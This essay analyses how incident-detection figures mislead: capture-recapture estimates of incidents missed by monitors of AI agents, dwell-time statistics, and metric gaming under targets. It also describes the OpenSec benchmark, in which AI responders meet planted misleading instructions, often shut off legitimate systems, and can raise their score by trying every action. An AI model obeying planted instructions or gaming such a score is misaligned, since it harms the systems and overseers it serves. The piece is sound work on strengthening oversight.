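A company with two separate ways of finding incidents can estimate how many it has missed by using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate how many frogs live in a pond. They catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) suggests using the same method to estimate how many security flaws in a piece of software remain undiscovered.

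Suppose a monitor finds 60 incidents and staff report 20, of which 15 are also among the monitor's 60. The monitor has caught 15 of the 20 that staff noticed, or 75%. If it catches 75% of all incidents, its 60 detections imply a total of

60 × 20 / 15 = 80

The monitor and the staff have found 60 + 20 − 15 = 65 different incidents, so an estimated 15 remain unseen. An adjusted formula for small samples, which *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* used to estimate undiagnosed or unrecorded cases, adds 1 to each of the three numbers and subtracts 1 from the result, giving a total of 79 incidents. With so few incidents, the 95% range for the total runs from the 65 already known to about 95, so even under ideal conditions the number unseen could be between 0 and about 30.

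This method depends on conditions that are rarely all met. The number of incidents must stay the same between the two searches, and the company has to recognise when both sources have found the same one. The sources must also work independently, and each must be as likely to find one incident as another. That last condition is the hardest to meet, because a monitor and the staff would both easily notice a deleted database but could both miss a small change to a pricing rule.

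The numbers above would look exactly the same if there were really 140 incidents, of which 40 were conspicuous and 100 were subtle:

| | Conspicuous incidents | Subtle incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the monitor | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Reported by staff | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by both | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 100 | 80 |

Within each group, the monitor and the staff work independently and the formula gives the right answer. But 14 of the 15 incidents that both found are conspicuous ones, so the monitor catches 75% of the incidents that staff report, a much higher share than it catches overall. Applying the formula to the two groups combined gives an estimate of 15 unseen incidents, when the real number is 75.

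Disease surveillance has the same problem. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, which can make the estimated total number of cases too low and reporting look more complete than it is.

Geer relays a partial remedy from research on software design reviews, which is to group faults that are about equally easy to find and estimate the total for each group separately. For the incidents in the table, this gives the correct totals, 40 and 100. However, the estimate for subtle incidents depends on the single incident that both sources found. If they had both found two of the same incidents, the estimate would have been 50, and if they had found none in common, the formula would have meant dividing by zero. A company also has to know which incidents are subtle, and the ones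 it has found may be the least subtle of them.

Sources can also influence each other directly. If an analyst sees an alert and asks the agent's owner about it, and the owner then files a report, the incident appears in both lists although only the monitor found it. Suppose this explains 5 of the 15 shared incidents. Staff then found only 15 incidents independently, 10 of which are shared, and the estimated total rises from 80 to 90. If staff instead don't report incidents that the monitor has already flagged, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

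*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because researchers can't check whether two are independent without a third. But more sources don't always make the estimate reliable. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) used records of drug treatment, arrests and probation to estimate how many people in England were problem users of opiates or crack cocaine. The authorities often refer people from one of these services to another. Four models with different assumptions about how the sources were linked all fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. When prison records were added as a fourth source, the best-fitting model gave an even less plausible estimate of 1.6 million.

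Jones and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a model by studying how the sources are connected. A company can do this better than an epidemiologist because it can record whether staff noticed each incident before or after they heard about an alert. If it removes staff reports prompted by alerts, the main remaining error is probably that both sources are more likely to pick up conspicuous incidents, so it should treat the estimate as a minimum.

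The best second source wouldn't depend on how noticeable an incident is. For agents, the company could pick trajectories at random and have people read them carefully, whether or not the monitor had flagged them. But harmful trajectories are rare. If there were 140 among 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 14,000 to come across 20, and they would miss some of the 20. Random reading would also leave out any agents whose trajectories the company doesn't keep.

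A related method estimates whether there are kinds of failure that nobody has seen. If 8 of the 100 incidents a company has found are the only ones of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next incident has an 8% chance of being a new kind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests a more elaborate approach on records of AI agents at work, using an AI judge to identify failures and sort them into categories. Because the researchers drew the test cases from a fixed collection, they could calculate the true probability of meeting a new kind of failure. That probability began at around 15% and fell slowly to just below 10%. A company could use this approach to estimate whether to expect new kinds of failure, but it would miss any kind that the AI judge doesn't recognise as a failure.

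## Whether breach statistics reflect defenders or attackers

In 2011 the median intruder in Mandiant's investigations had been in the victim's network for 416 days before anyone noticed. The median had fallen to 146 days by 2015 and 10 by 2023, then rose to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The overall fall could mean that defenders became about 30 times faster, but the median would also fall if attackers switched to crimes that victims notice quickly. Ransomware is one of these, because the attackers can't collect a ransom without telling the victim.

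Kutscher gives separate medians for intrusions that organisations discovered themselves and for those they heard about from outside, which includes hearing from the attacker:

| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Own discovery (days) | Notice from outside (days) | Share discovered by the organisation itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
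| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

### How an intrusion gets into Mandiant's figures

Mandiant's figures include an intrusion only if the victim finds out about it and Mandiant then investigates. *M-Trends 2018* (2018) acknowledged that this probably skews the figures towards organisations that learned of the intrusion from someone else, since a company that failed to notice an intruder is less likely to trust itself to investigate. A company whose own team finds and removes an intruder within hours has little reason to hire an outside investigator. So the figures probably leave out many of the quickest detections, as well as the intrusions that nobody ever finds.

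The choice of clients can even affect the direction of the trend. Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion fell from 24 days to 21 in 2021, but Sophos (2022), another security company, reported that its own median had risen from 11 days to 15. Both companies could be right about their own cases. Sophos attributed its rise to criminals who break in, work out what the access is worth, and then sell it. Intruders stayed for about 51 days on average at its smaller customers, those with up to 250 employees.

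Mandiant's dataset is also smaller than its stated size of more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025 might suggest. The percentages in its breakdown of dwell times fit a total of 412 cases, 54 of them ransomware.

### How much of the fall is due to ransomware

The sharpest proportional drop came in 2020, when median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24. Ransomware rose from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's cases in the same year, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*. CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the drop to both the rise in ransomware and better detection.

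A rough calculation suggests that each accounts for about half of the drop. Ransomware cases are short, so nearly all of them fall below the overall median, and a larger share of them lowers that median even if no type of case is discovered any sooner. When ransomware makes up 14 of every 100 cases, the median is the time by which 36 of the other 86, or 42%, have been discovered. When it makes up 25, the median is the time by which 25 of the other 75, or 33%, have been discovered.

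Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* puts the 2020 median for cases without ransomware at 45 days. If those cases follow a log-normal distribution whose spread fits both that median and the overall median of 24 days, the increase in ransomware cases alone would have cut the overall median from 56 days to about 40.

The 45-day median also shows that some of the improvement was real. The 2019 median of 56 days included some ransomware, and without it would have been at least 56. Detection of other intrusions must therefore have become at least a fifth faster in 2020, and their median fell again in 2021, to 36 days. Ransomware was detected in about five days in 2021, but Mandiant's Steven Stone warned that quick detection might only mean that the malicious software had been activated.

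SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact* suggests that dwell times may have fallen more because of the growth of ransomware than because of better defences. That could be true of 2020, but it doesn't explain the whole decline. The median dwell time had already fallen from 416 days to 56 by 2019, when ransomware was still only 14% of cases.

Ransomware doesn't explain the low figures of recent years either. It made up 13% of cases in 2025, about half its share in 2020, yet the median was lower than in 2020. Of the 2025 cases without ransomware, 40.5% were detected within a week and another 18.7% within 30 days. Their median must lie between 8 and 30 days, and is probably around 16. Leaving out every ransomware case would add only about two days to the overall median.

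Most of the long fall therefore seems to reflect faster discovery. Organisations that found intruders themselves took a median of 56 days in 2015 and 9 in 2025. Ransom notes can't explain this, because Mandiant counts them as notice from outside. Ransomware cases that organisations discovered themselves didn't lower the 2025 figure either, since their median was 12 days. But other attacks may also have become easier to notice, and people outside the victim organisations deserve some of the credit. The intrusions that police, security companies and other outside parties report now have a median age of 26 days, whereas the median for all outside notices in 2015 was 320 days.

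In 2025 organisations still learned of 14% of intrusions from the attacker. They discovered 52% themselves and heard about 34% from outside parties. The attacker's share was 44% in ransomware cases, but these were only 13% of all cases, so they account for about 6 of the 14 percentage points. Most of the other notifications from attackers probably came from groups that steal data and threaten to publish it but don't encrypt anything.

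### Why the median rose in 2025

Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 days to 14 largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who get jobs under false identities to earn money for the regime. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days. The IT workers resemble AI agents in that the organisation itself gave them access.

Slow cases can raise an average without any change in how well organisations detect intruders. If fast cases average 6 days, slow ones average 150, and 10% of cases are slow, the mean is

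0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 150 = 20.4 days

If the slow share rises to 20%, the mean becomes

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 150 = 34.8 days

The mean has risen by 71%, although every organisation detects each kind of intruder as quickly as before. An average can rise even while everyone improves. If defenders cut detection time to 5 days for the fast cases and 100 days for the slow ones while the share of slow cases doubled, the mean would rise from 20.4 days to 24.

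One remedy is to calculate the mean for both years using the same mix of cases, as demographers do when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. With 10% slow cases in both years, the mean falls from 20.4 days to 14.5, which correctly shows an improvement. A company could do the same for incidents involving its AI agents, since the mix of data leaks and deletions may also change from year to year.

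Mandiant's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the threat clusters Mandiant observed, and financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. A cluster is a set of activity that analysts attribute to the same attacker. One cluster can account for many intrusions or just one, so a doubling of espionage clusters doesn't mean that espionage cases doubled.

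The figures for how organisations found out are also hard to square with a general slowdown. Kutscher (2025), in *M-Trends 2025*, gives the medians for 2024:

| How the organisation found out | Share of cases, 2024 | Share of cases, 2025 | Median, 2024 (days) | Median, 2025 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own discovery | 43% | 52% | 10 | 9 |
| An outside party | 43% | 34% | 26 | 26 |
| The attacker | 14% | 14% | 5 | 7 |
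| All cases | 100% | 100% | 11 | 14 |

The overall median rose even though only the attackers' notices became slower and organisations' own discoveries, which are much faster than outside notices, became more common. This can happen because an overall median, unlike an overall mean, can't be calculated from the subgroups' medians and sizes. It depends on the whole spread of cases, and it can jump when few cases lie near the middle.

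The figure for all notices from outside, which rose from 11 days to 25, is an even better example. It combines the attackers' notices with those from police and security companies, whose own median was 26 days in both years. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports the rise as a change in "external notification", so a reader could conclude that police and security companies took more than twice as long to warn victims as before.

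Mandiant's breakdown of cases by time to discovery suggests that the mean fell in 2025. The share of cases that took between a week and six months to discover rose from 41.5% to 46.8%, but the share that took longer fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. If each of Mandiant's six ranges is assigned a typical length, such as 90 days for one to six months and two years for one to five years, the mean comes to roughly 104 days in 2024 and 91 in 2025. Different assumed lengths would change these figures, but the mean would still fall as long as cases within each range were about as long in both years.

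The rise in the median could also be due to chance. If the 412 cases were a random sample, the true median for 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 19 days, a range that includes the previous year's 11. The fall from 416 days is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why IBM's average is so much longer

In IBM's 2026 survey of 602 breached organisations, identifying a breach took 183 days on average, and containing it took another 64. IBM gathers the data with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, according to *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). Only the 183 days are comparable to Mandiant's 14-day dwell time, because dwell time ends at detection.

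Most of the gap between IBM's and Mandiant's figures probably comes from comparing a mean with a median. IBM's figure is 13 times Mandiant's median, but only about twice Mandiant's estimated 2025 mean of roughly 91 days.

The two companies also study different events. IBM studies data breaches, but Kutscher reports evidence of data theft in only 40% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. If a security team catches an intruder before they take anything, the case can lower Mandiant's average but may not count as a data breach. IBM's figures therefore probably include fewer intrusions that were caught quickly.

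Mandiant and IBM may also measure from different starting points. Mandiant counts from the first evidence of compromise its investigators find, whereas IBM's survey relies on organisations' reports of their own breaches, and those organisations may differ in where they start counting or what they mean by "identify".

SecurityWeek prefers Mandiant's data because they come from investigations rather than a vendor's survey. That is a good reason to trust the dates in individual cases, but it doesn't make Mandiant's clients more typical than IBM's respondents. Neither 14 days nor 183 days is the time an ordinary organisation takes to notice an ordinary intrusion.

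### The attacks on one research centre

A single organisation's records can include the small incidents that would never reach Mandiant. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the nine-person security operations centre of a supercomputing institute in Illinois. They analysed 115 million network alerts from four years (2018 to 2022) and the centre's reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years.

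The centre detected 66% of the attacks on the day they began, while only 41.5% of Mandiant's 2025 cases were discovered within a week. The centre's records include attacks it could handle without outside help, so the difference doesn't show that it is better at detection than Mandiant's clients. The 66% also leaves out many of the 227 attacks, because only 123 of the reports give a start time. If most of the attacks left out began long before they were detected, the true share is lower.

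Investigating an attack took much longer, 53 days on average and up to 253, though only 28 attacks had the dates needed to calculate this. The 53 days measure investigation time, and containment can be much faster. In November 2021, for example, an attacker got into a database server at 03:42 through an account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, after the server had begun scanning other computers. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11 and immediately cut the server off.

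The time to detect was therefore about three and a half hours, and containment followed almost at once. The centre didn't get a copy of the server for forensic analysis until 23 December, more than six weeks later, but the attacker had no access during that time. An organisation that counted those weeks as response time would look very slow, even though it had stopped the attack within hours.

The study contains clear evidence that detection times depend partly on defenders. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. Discoveries were most common on Mondays and least common on Sundays. The centre operates around the clock but has fewer people available at night. Extra night staff might well have shortened its detection times without any change in the attacks.

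The attackers' behaviour mattered at least as much. Of the 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, Yang and colleagues could link 1,114 to successful attacks. The database intruder set off 1,101 of these, mostly by trying to log in to other computers. No alert fired during the break-in itself, and the researchers note that an attacker who then stayed quiet could have been difficult to detect.

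Network alerts failed to reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. In one of the four, the intruder took only a small amount of data, and in another, the intruder sent a few phishing emails. Users reported two of the four, and the centre learned of the others from other people or tools. If more attackers acted in ways that trigger alerts, the centre's detection times would probably fall even if its staff and software stayed the same.

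### Comparing similar cases

Comparisons are more useful between cases of the same type that came to light in the same way. In 2017 the median dwell time in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA) rose from 106 days to 175, while in the Americas it fell from 99 to 75.5. Defenders in EMEA seemed to be slower and getting worse.

Mandiant attributed the rise to national police forces, which had expanded their programmes for notifying victims and uncovered intrusions that were already old. Stuart McKenzie, a vice president at Mandiant, called this a positive development that nonetheless "increases the dwell time statistic" (Bisson, 2018). Among organisations that discovered the intruder themselves, the median dwell time was 24.5 days in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 42.5 days in the Americas. By that measure, security teams were faster in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, even though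 the region's overall figure was worse.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two regions may have faced different attackers. Comparing only ransomware cases, or only espionage, would partly solve that problem but leave fewer cases. Mandiant's 2025 figures include a median of eight days for ransomware that outside parties reported. If there were 54 ransomware cases, that median comes from only about eight of them, so a change of several days the following year would be weak evidence of a real change.

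The same care applies when a company uses Mandiant's figures as a benchmark, because median dwell time varies with the type of intrusion. A company with a median of 10 days would beat the overall figure of 14, but if all its intrusions were ransomware, it would be slightly slower than Mandiant's ransomware median of 9 days. If they were all espionage, 10 days would be very quick compared with 122, although the company might have missed the intruders who were better at hiding.

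## What happens when the times become targets

A company that compares its detection times with Mandiant's may then set a target, such as a median of under ten days. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

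Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out one reason for this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their model is about an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Suppose a security analyst divides effort between speed (x) and care (y), where care includes investigating odd alerts and searching old records. The manager can measure only speed, and pays a bonus for it. In a simple version of the model, the analyst chooses x and y to maximise

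(m + b)x + my − (½x² + ½y² + kxy)

Here m is how much the analyst wants to do each task well without any bonus, and b is the bonus for speed. The part in the last brackets is the cost of the effort. It includes k, a number below 1 that reflects how much work on one task makes the other more tiring. The analyst's best choices are

x = (m(1 − k) + b) / (1 − k²)

y = (m(1 − k) − kb) / (1 − k²)

If m is 1, k is 0.5 and there is no bonus, the analyst puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. A bonus of 0.5 doubles the effort on speed to 1.33 and halves the effort on care to 0.33. A bonus of 1 reduces the effort on care to zero.

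Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the best bonus for a measured task can be zero if rewarding that task draws effort away from an important task that nobody can measure. Incident detection fits this description well, because a manager can time the incidents the team found but can't count the ones it missed. However, their model also allows work on one task to make the other easier. An analyst who learns the search tools thoroughly to work faster may also investigate better. A bonus for speed would then increase care as well, so the model doesn't imply that every target does harm.

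### Ways to improve a time without better oversight

In the invented incident described earlier, the time to detect was 70 minutes, from the agent's first deletion at 09:00 until a person read the alert at 10:10. The company could report 45 minutes by starting the clock at the alert, which came at 09:25. This could happen without dishonesty, because the alert has an automatic timestamp, whereas someone has to read the trajectory to find the first deletion. Rootly's *Incident response metrics*, a guide from a company that sells incident software, recommends setting the start time from logs in the review afterwards, because incidents often begin well before anyone declares them.

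An analyst can also shorten the recorded detection time by acknowledging an alert without reading it. If someone had acknowledged the alert at 09:26 and the company had counted that as detection, the recorded time would have been 26 minutes, even though nobody understood the alert any sooner. Rootly warns that acknowledgement targets for individuals mostly lead people to acknowledge quickly and start work later. Google Cloud describes a worse outcome, in which managers treat time to detect as the time taken to deal with an alert, push analysts to shorten it, and end up missing attacks.

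Closing an incident too soon can shorten its recorded duration. Suppose the team closes an incident that began at 09:00, reopens it at 15:00 when the agent starts deleting records again, and resolves it at 15:30. The incident lasted six and a half hours, but Rootly's software replaces the start time with the time of reopening, so subtracting the start time from the resolution time gives 30 minutes. Somebody has to look in the incident's timeline to find the original start time.

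Counting trivial incidents can sharply lower average times. If a company has four serious incidents of five hours each and starts counting 16 minor ones of ten minutes each, the mean falls from five hours to 68 minutes and the median falls to ten minutes. Duplicate reports of a short incident have the same effect. Palo Alto Networks' *Do Your SOC Metrics Incentivize Bad Behavior?* warns that individual analysts can improve their figures by choosing easy cases. An IT support worker complained to Communications of the ACM that anyone in the job could look like a star by closing lots of trivial tickets.

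All of these mainly affect the records or who does which work. Cutting back on look-back reviews is more serious because it leaves real incidents undiscovered. Finding old incidents raises the average detection time, so a manager with a target to meet has an incentive to cancel the next review, and can truthfully say that cancelling it saves money.

### What analysts and managers report

Most of the direct evidence from security teams is testimony. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from security operations centres in six industries. The managers relied mainly on numbers such as tickets per analyst and mean detection and response times. Half of the analysts who discussed these measures considered them inefficient, compared with one manager in ten.

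The analysts saw the numbers as a way for managers to show improvement that hadn't happened. One said that event counts usually included false alarms and helped "to make it seem like your SOC is improving". Half of the managers considered slow response a problem, compared with a fifth of the analysts. One manager had set time limits from 30 minutes for the most urgent attacks to 48 hours for the least urgent. The team met them 87% of the time, but the manager was still unhappy and wanted more automation.

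The sample is small, so half the analysts means four people at most. In some cases a manager chose which analyst would take part, which may have kept out some of the harshest critics. The interviews show that analysts distrust the figures, but not how often anyone manipulates them.

Gwavava and Morin (2025), in *Mismatched SOCs*, compared such figures with a manager's judgement at a student-run centre with 11 part-time analysts. They ranked the analysts on four measures, including the average time between opening a ticket and closing it, and the manager rated each analyst on nine qualities, such as diligence, problem solving and communication. The three analysts who closed tickets fastest were among the four with the lowest ratings, and the slowest had the third-highest.

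Across all 11 analysts, the rank correlation between speed and rating is about −0.5, which could be chance in such a small group. The fastest analyst handled fewer and less serious tickets than most, so Gwavava and Morin suggest they may have been choosing easy work. The analyst who handled the most tickets, and the most serious ones, ranked eighth for speed. The manager's ratings didn't measure missed attacks, so these results don't show that the faster analysts missed more. The study also has no comparison period without performance figures, so it can't show whether the figures changed anyone's behaviour.

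Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that analysts judged on how fast they close tickets will dismiss alerts as false positives instead of investigating them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*. Yet he also thinks that time to detect and time to respond are the only figures worth reporting outside the team.

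These positions are compatible because the time to close a ticket and the time to detect an attack measure different things. Suppose an analyst dismisses a real attack after 20 seconds and a colleague discovers it a month later. The dismissal improves the average time to close a ticket, but the time to detect the attack is a month. If nobody ever discovers the attack, the dismissal still improves the average closing time, and the attack is never included in the detection figure. Chismon therefore recommends measuring detection with mock attacks, so that the missed ones are also recorded.

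### A hospital target that saved lives

The research on England's hospitals is much stronger, and it shows that a time target can do a lot of good even when staff game it. From 2004, emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this to 95% in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over poor results. In 2011/12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week was fined $300 for each patient who had waited too long, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, describe the wider system as targets combined with "an element of terror". They argue that it rested on the assumptions that a part of performance could stand for the whole and that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter.

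Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated how the target affected patients. They had no systematic waiting times from before 2004 and no English hospitals without the target to compare with, so they used the distribution of waiting times, which has a very large spike at four hours. They estimated what the distribution would have been without the target, and then how treatment and deaths differed from what they would expect for the same mix of patients.

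The target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes, or 8%, for the patients it affected. Patients whose waits it cut from just over four hours to under four waited 59 minutes less on average. Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital, and the extra patients received so little treatment that Gruber and colleagues consider many of these admissions placeholders to meet the target. The extra admissions raised the government's payments for inpatients by roughly 5%.

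But deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. The reduction was 3% after a year, partly because more patients in the comparison had died by then. The researchers compared different groups of patients to find out whether faster treatment or the extra admissions had saved lives. The target's effect on waiting varied with how ill patients were, while its effect on admissions varied with how crowded the hospital was. The fall in deaths varied with illness but not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits were responsible. Most of the reduction was also in conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

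The estimate depends on the assumption that staff didn't select patients for faster treatment in ways that also affected their chances of survival. Gruber and colleagues checked this against the patients' recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference, although staff may have noticed things that weren't recorded.

A hospital has two advantages over a security team. Patients register when they arrive, so staff can't improve the average by failing to notice them. Deaths also go into a separate record that emergency staff don't control, which let researchers check whether shorter waits had helped. To copy the hospitals' success with a target for its AI agents, a company would need something similar, such as a count of incidents that doesn't depend on the team whose times are measured.

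### When an AI model responds too quickly

Speed can also conflict with accuracy when the incident responder is an AI model. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models from late 2025 in a simulated company under attack. The attacker gets a password through a fake email, moves to other computers and tries to steal data. The responder has 15 steps to read logs, alerts and emails, contain the attack and file a report. It can contain the attack by isolating a computer, blocking a web domain or resetting an account. Some of what it reads contains planted instructions meant to mislead it.

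Each model went through 40 simulated incidents:

| Model | Average step of first containment | Share of the 15 steps gone by then | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containment actions taken after checking trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 27% | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 57% | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 60% | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% |
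| Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 70% | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% |

In a wrong containment, the model shuts off something legitimate, which in a real company could take a working service offline. Barnes calls the share of incidents with at least one such mistake the false-positive rate. It differs from a monitor's false-positive rate because every incident here involves a real attack. All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too.

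GPT-5.2 was the fastest and made mistakes in the most incidents, while Sonnet 4.5 was the slowest and made them in the fewest. Despite taking longer, Sonnet 4.5 looked at trusted evidence about the target before only 39.2% of its containment actions, barely more than GPT-5.2's 37.5%.

Most of the difference comes from the 15 incidents in which Sonnet 4.5 contained nothing. It made at least one mistake in 18 of the 25 incidents where it did act, or 72%, not far below GPT-5.2's 82.5%. Sonnet 4.5's average of 10.6 steps presumably leaves out the other 15 incidents, just as a time to detect leaves out missed incidents.

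Which model a company should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 made mistakes in 15 more of the 40 incidents but left 15 fewer attacks uncontained. GPT-5.2 is the better choice if letting an attack run does more harm than a typical set of wrong shutdowns, even before counting any benefit from stopping attackers earlier. If the wrong shutdowns do more harm, Sonnet 4.5 is better. Neither the time to first containment nor the share of incidents with mistakes is enough to decide between them.

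OpenSec's scoring shows how easily a target can reward the wrong behaviour. A model gains a point for each correct containment, loses half a point for each wrong one up to a limit, and loses a tenth of a point for every step it takes. It loses nothing for failing to contain an attack. Sonnet 4.5 made mistakes in the fewest incidents of the four models but had the lowest average score, 2.37, compared with 3.07 for GPT-5.2. Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by trying every available action, and warns against choosing a model for real use by the total score.

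Four models are too few to establish how speed and accuracy are related, and Barnes didn't instruct any model to work faster or slower. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, a company that chose its automated responder by containment time alone would have picked the model that made mistakes in the most incidents.

### Legal clocks that start at awareness

Laws set targets too. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, an organisation must report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours where feasible. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues (2023), in *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches*, explain that the 72 hours begin when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. Recent rules on AI work similarly:

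| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, for high-risk systems | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of a serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | The developer becomes aware that its model played a part in a serious incident | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
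| California's SB 53 (2025) | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | The developer learns of a safety incident, or of facts that make it reasonable to believe one has happened | 72 hours |

The code is voluntary, whereas SB 53 is a law that took effect in January 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. A company therefore has to check the current version of each law before relying on these deadlines.

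Suppose AI agents at two companies start copying customer data to a public website on 1 March. The first company notices on 1 October and tells the regulator two days later. It meets the deadline of reporting within 72 hours of noticing, even though its customers' data was exposed for seven months. The second company notices the next day, 2 March, but misses the deadline because it doesn't report the fault until 7 March.

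A company that doesn't monitor its agents will rarely have to report anything. Monitoring reveals incidents, and each one can lead to paperwork, bad publicity or a fine. If the reporting clock starts only when somebody concludes that an incident has occurred, even a company with a good monitor has a reason to delay deciding what an alert means. The RAISE Act reduces this incentive because the clock can also start when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

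It is sensible for a reporting deadline to run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If it ran from the incident's onset, a company that discovered a six-month-old incident would already have missed the deadline and would have a strong reason to hide the incident. But because the deadline runs from awareness, a record of meeting it is almost no evidence of how quickly a company notices incidents.

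Deadlines can also become the normal time to report. Many US states give companies 30 to 60 days to tell the people affected by a breach, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that companies took, on average, the longest time the law allowed. Companies spend some of that time working out what happened, but the pattern resembles the spike at four hours in hospitals.

A separate duty to look for incidents is the main way to offset the incentive not to find them. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lives, and to keep automatic logs for at least six months. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Such duties make it harder to benefit from ignorance, although a company could still comply with a monitor that misses most of the important incidents.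 The GDPR also requires companies to document every known breach, including those too minor to report, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. These records help a regulator check whether a company hid a breach it knew about, but not whether it looked for breaches in the first place.

Regulators can also weaken the incentive by not treating a high number of reports as a bad sign. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues calculate from EU figures that there were about 15,400 breach notifications per 100,000 firms in the Netherlands and about 140 in Italy. Dutch firms are very unlikely to be more than 100 times worse at security. The researchers suggest that high figures may reflect better detection and a more cautious business culture. They also relay a proposal that notices to affected people should give the date the organisation detected the breach. If reports also gave the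 date the breach began, a company that took seven months to notice it could no longer appear to have acted promptly.

### Making the figures harder to game

The easiest protection is for a company to write down which events start and stop each clock, and to mark the date on its charts whenever it changes these definitions. Rootly also recommends removing duplicates and false alarms, treating reopened cases consistently, and tracking how often cases reopen. These steps prevent most of the tricks with timestamps. They don't help when a company cancels look-back reviews, because incidents that nobody finds are never timed.

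A second measure can show what the first leaves out. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* even calls a measure on its own useless, and recommends reading detection time alongside detection accuracy. The choice of second measure matters, however. A company that paired OpenSec's containment times with the share of incidents with mistakes would notice GPT-5.2's errors but not the attacks that Sonnet 4.5 let run. Similarly, one manager told Kokulu and colleagues that eliminating every false positive alert was possible but would mean missing some real attacks. A company therefore needs to measure both missed attacks and false alarms alongside speed, and measuring missed attacks requires planted incidents or another independent count.

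Outside auditors can look for incidents missing from the team's own figures. They could pick closed alerts at random, investigate them again and use the original trajectories to time any real incidents. If the team wrongly dismissed 10% of its alerts, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of them. If it wrongly dismissed 1%, the chance would be only about 40%, and auditors would need to sample around 300 alerts to raise it to 95%. They would also have to look at activity that never raised an alert. Mock attacks can test whether harmful activity goes unnoticed. Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports Chismon's view that exercises in which attackers and defenders cooperate are often better value than secret ones, because the time saved on staying hidden can be spent testing more routes of attack.

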